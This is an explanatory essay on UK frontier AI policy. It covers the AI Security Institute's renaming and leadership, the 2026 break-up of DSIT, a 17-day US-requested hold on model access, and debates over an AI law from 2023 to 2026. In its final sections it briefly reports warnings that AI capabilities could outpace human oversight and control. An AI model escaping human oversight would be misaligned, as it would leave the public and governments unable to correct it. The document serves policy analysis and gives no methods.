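Hogarth defended the change by arguing that the Institute had concentrated on security from the start. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* also reports disappointment from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on making AI and data serve society. The launch paper does not entirely support Hogarth, since it listed harm to society, including bias and discrimination, among the first priorities for testing. His claim fits the AI Safety Institute's early work better, since its first published results covered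 hacking, weapons knowledge, safeguards and autonomy, but not bias.

The institute continued some of its research on society after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. It has published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. In 2026 it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model therefore has less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

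### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on 20 July. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, science and innovation joined the business department, digital services and online safety went to the culture department, and AI strategy and the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments.

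The government argued that a separate department for technology made little sense because technology underpins the whole economy and every public service. It wanted AI near the Prime Minister to speed up its use across the state. A new AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, would lead this work.

This group has little in common with the 2023 Taskforce beyond its name and model. Ministers compared both to the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The new group aims to increase growth and improve public services. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes it as the Prime Minister's taskforce, but only Vallance reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce itself reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who is the most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Civil Service World's *Director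 general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Oliver Ilott, the Institute's founding director, as the official in charge.

Dunlop thought the reorganisation was a mistake. Breaking up a department can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and DSIT had only just recovered from the upheaval of being set up. She argued that if Burnham thought DSIT was too weak, he should have backed it. She also pointed out that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. That service had struggled to modernise government when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

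The confusion she predicted came quickly. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee wrote to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). At the end of November, the Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

Dunlop's case is strongest on the use of AI in public services, where the reorganisation has split up people who need to work together. It is weaker for the Institute, which probably needs the security agencies and the Prime Minister's attention more than it needs the Government Digital Service. She does not discuss a possible conflict between the Institute and the taskforce it is now housed with. The taskforce's job is to get AI into use quickly, and the Institute's findings will sometimes be a reason to slow down.

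The Institute also got a new director that summer. Ilott had moved up to a senior DSIT post in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had taken over as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). De Zoete, the former Sunak adviser who had helped to set up the Institute, returned to government under Labour in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, according to Trendall. He became the Institute's director in August (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

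Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on at the institute as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The 17 days without access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the Institute until American officials had finished testing them. A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To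 Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Americans had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the Institute could no longer take its access for granted.

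In November 2023 Matt Rodda had asked Donelan what would stop a company from pulling out of the testing agreement. The trouble later started with the US government, whose own testers Donelan had made the Institute's closest partners. Companies that had become used to cooperating with Britain stopped as soon as it asked them to wait.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the Institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham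 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The paper Donelan presented in November 2023 had already conceded that developers were better at making AI systems powerful than at making them safe.

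## The argument against rushing to legislate

Donelan argued that it was too early for a law on frontier AI, but never that Britain could do without one. She held this position from the UK government's White Paper of March 2023 until she left office. In her foreword to the White Paper, she warned that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses.

The government did expect to pass one small law, which would give regulators a duty to have due regard to the White Paper's five principles. Regulators would have to consider the principles, but the duty would not require them to reach any particular decision. The law would follow a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", and ministers would drop the idea if regulators applied the principles well without it.

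In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a tightly focused AI bill in the next session of Parliament. The King's Speech of 7 November, which lists the government's planned bills, did not include one. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, was disappointed. He said in Wired-Gov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) that this was the last chance to pass significant legislation before the general election, and that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international standard.

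### Her reasons for waiting

Donelan gave her fullest explanation to Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December 2023. She said that no country fully grasped the risks, and that governments had to understand what the technology could do before they could legislate properly. Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative on the committee, agreed. He said everyone was shouting "legislate" but nobody was telling him what the law should contain.

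This is a good reason not to write detailed safety rules, but a weaker one against requiring companies to report what they are building or to let the state test it, because such a law would help the government learn about the risks.

She also repeated what she had told Rodda in November, that a law would take about a year and so come too late for the next models. If anything, that estimate was optimistic, since the Online Safety Act, which she had steered through much of its passage, took 19 months from its introduction. The delay also doesn't explain why ministers couldn't have started on a law alongside the voluntary testing, to be ready for the models after that.

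Her third worry was that an early law would be a bad one. She told MPs that some EU member states feared their own AI Act would stifle innovation. In February she told peers that she did not want to "bind our hands" with something already out of date when it became law, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). But how quickly a law becomes outdated depends a good deal on how Parliament writes it. An act can set a general duty and leave the technical details to ministers or a regulator, who can change them much faster.

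Donelan thought other tools could work sooner than legislation. The companies had published their safety policies and agreed to testing, and the Institute could already evaluate models. She complained that people tended to presume legislation was the only answer, but she also said every country would obviously have to legislate eventually. So she and her critics mostly disagreed about when to legislate and whether some parts of a law could come first.

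### Greg Clark's one-clause bill

Clark pressed her on the duty the government had said it expected to introduce. He asked how a one-clause bill requiring existing regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation, if that was the worry.

Donelan answered that regulators already had to follow the law, and that the White Paper was meant to make their work more consistent. Clark asked what the problem with the duty would be. She said it was only one aspect of what people might want in a law, and he replied that the government itself had said this aspect would be needed. She accepted that Britain would eventually legislate, but thought it would be "very peculiar" to pass a one-clause bill on the duty and leave the other issues untouched.

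Her reasons for delaying a broad law don't work well against this narrow one. Ministers had already written the principles, so they did not need the Institute's research before asking regulators to consider them. Principles as general as fairness and transparency were unlikely to go out of date within a year. The duty would have fallen on regulators rather than companies, so any effect on innovation would have been indirect. Her remaining objection was that the bill would look odd on its own, but Parliament often passes very short bills.

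She could have given a better answer by pointing out that the White Paper had made the duty depend on how the trial period went, and that nine months was arguably too short to tell. The government gave roughly this answer two months later, when it said that working without a legal duty offered "critical adaptability" and that it would keep the question under review.

Clark's bill would also have done little about frontier AI, for which no existing regulator was clearly responsible.

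### The February 2024 response

Donelan published the UK government's response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024. The government defended its general approach but admitted that regulating AI by its use could miss serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A single flaw in one of these models could cause harm across many sectors at once.

DSIT illustrated the problem with an imaginary accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant because a foreign company trained the underlying model on biased employment data. It would be difficult under equality law to hold anyone but the accountancy firm liable, although the firm is badly placed to find the fault, let alone fix it.

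The department's early thinking was to put binding requirements on the small number of companies developing such models. Whether the rules covered a model would depend on the computing power used to train it and its results on tests of risky capabilities. Officials would adjust the thresholds as the technology changed. Developers might have to be open about their training data, manage risks, meet corporate governance standards and act against misuse or bias. The government had not decided who would enforce these requirements, or whether a developer might have to pause work on a model.

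Nor did it commit itself to a date. It would consider legislating only if it concluded that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- it could make the measures mandatory without unduly holding back innovation and competition

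Each of these five conditions is reasonable to require before passing a law, but together they set a high bar. Ministers did not say how bad things would have to get before they considered safeguards inadequate. A government that preferred to wait could nearly always find an unmet condition. However, the government had just described gaps in existing powers, so by its own account one of the five conditions was already close to being met.

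The government also announced the £10 million for regulators in this response. It asked several of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April.

### Reports of a draft law

In mid-April 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were working on legislation. According to the summary in City AM's *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models*, developers of the most advanced models would have to share their algorithms with the government and prove they had carried out safety tests. Bloomberg's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024) also relied on unnamed sources, who said DSIT officials were in the early stages of devising a law. No bill was imminent, and the government would probably wait for the next French-hosted AI conference before consulting anyone. Sunak's spokesman said Britain was in no rush but that all countries would eventually need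 some form of AI legislation.

"Drafting" was probably too strong a word for what DSIT was doing. One of the Financial Times's sources said only that the department was "developing its thinking", and the ideas were close to those Donelan had published in February. The reports are believable, but they do not show that her department had secretly abandoned her public position.

She restated that position in the Commons on 17 April. Chris Elmore, a Labour MP, asked why the government had been slow to introduce safeguards for the most advanced models. Donelan called this "absolute tosh" and said she would rather understand the risks than "produce out-of-date legislation as a gimmick", according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). Nia Griffith, also Labour, asked for a timeframe. Donelan replied that Griffith was confusing legislation with regulation, which she said Britain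 already had plenty of. She said the government would legislate but wanted to get the law right, and she gave no date.

### Labour, the committee and the voluntary promises

In the week after the Bletchley summit, Labour's Matt Rodda said it was confusing for the public to hear Sunak describe AI as a danger to their way of life and then say he was in no rush to regulate it. Donelan replied that Britain had multiple regulators working to the White Paper's principles, according to the Inverness Courier's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. Her answer was fair for a bank or a hospital using AI, but it was a poor one for the companies building frontier models, as her department's own paper made clear three months later.

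Peter Kyle, Labour's science spokesman, made a more specific complaint on 21 February 2024, asking Donelan why she was waiting for a Labour government to introduce mandatory reporting on frontier AI. He said the government accepted that every country would need it, and that the United States and the EU had already brought it in. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records Donelan's reply that her plan was working and that Britain had the first institute to test models before release. She did not address reporting, a narrow measure that could have helped with her own worry about not understanding the risks.

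Kyle's examples were less settled than he suggested. The EU had agreed its AI Act but not yet formally adopted it. The American requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

In its final report, published in May 2024, the Commons committee still supported working through existing regulators, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any of them lacked the necessary powers. According to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient", especially compared with the leading AI developers' UK revenues.

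Donelan had defended the £10 million to the Lords in February, saying she wanted to find out what regulators needed before "just giving them a load of cash". Sarah Munby, her permanent secretary, had told MPs in December that some regulators, once they knew more about AI, no longer wanted powers they had first thought necessary. Both points have some force, but the department had not published a list of the gaps, so MPs could not check whether the money was anywhere near enough.

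Others doubted that the companies would keep their promises. At the December hearing, the Labour MP Graham Stringer said academics at Harvard had told him they worried that the industry was controlled by a few very clever libertarians with little regard for democracy. Donelan rejected this, saying that the companies were themselves uneasy about assessing their own work and had shown this by volunteering for testing. Clark was less convinced, and reminded her that large companies sometimes welcome rules that hold back smaller rivals.

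In April he asked whether the Institute had seen the models that developers were about to release, and whether the developers had changed anything at its request. She said the details were commercially sensitive, but that the government expected developers to act on any risks and was committed to holding them to account. The government had no obvious way to do so, apart from embarrassing them.

In her February paper, the government had warned more frankly that developers' commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary measures would be much harder to manage if more companies started building highly capable models. The committee suggested naming any developer that refused to let the Institute test a model before release, a remedy that needed no new law.

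### The comparison with Europe

Donelan's favourite contrast was with the EU, which had reached political agreement on its AI Act only days before the December hearing. Officials in Brussels expected their AI Office to need two to three years, which turned out to be about right. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models followed a year later. The Office could enforce those rules only from August 2026, two years and eight months after Donelan spoke. By then the British Institute had been testing models for almost three years.

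Britain had its testers sooner, but the Act gives the Office and its parent, the European Commission, powers that the Institute has never had. They can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model and order it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company cannot lawfully refuse the evaluation while it sells the model there. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

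Europe's experience partly supports her fear that early laws become outdated quickly. The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and included no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

It did not propose delaying the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to Donelan's ideas of February 2024. The strictest of these duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new act. So the EU was able to legislate for frontier models and still leave room to adjust.

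### Labour's promised law

In the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's government was more cautious in its first King's Speech that July, saying it would "seek to establish" such a law. In January 2025 the government told the Commons committee that it agreed AI-specific legislation was needed and would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The law firm Burges Salmon expected the consultation in the spring.

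Spring passed without a bill. In June Chris Bryant, a junior minister, told MPs that the government would introduce proposals as soon as it had some (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). In November a minister told the Lords that he could not confirm the timing of any bill (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, declined to speculate about future bills and pointed out that a range of existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Donelan had given Rodda much the same answer in 2023. Kyle had accused her of waiting for a Labour government, but he ran DSIT for 14 months without introducing a frontier AI bill.

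Pressure for a law grew after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said this was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

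In October the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This power is far stronger than the duty Clark wanted. But it is still a single clause on one part of the problem, which Donelan had thought a peculiar way to legislate, although this clause is part of a larger bill.

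A dedicated AI law remains some way off. On 30 November Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His government will seek common safeguards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and is giving this priority over a domestic law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

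Donelan wanted to wait until the government understood the risks, a reason that is somewhat weaker after three years of testing. Reynolds worries about bargaining power, because Britain depends on models that American companies make. This concern has some merit, since goodwill has brought Britain access that other countries lack. The Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

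But Britain has had trouble getting access without a law too. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) reports that in July its chair, Liam Byrne, was telling ministers that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. In September OpenAI and Anthropic held new models back from the Institute at the US government's request. One of Donelan's conditions for legislating was that ministers could no longer be confident in voluntary measures, and it is difficult to see how they could be after September.
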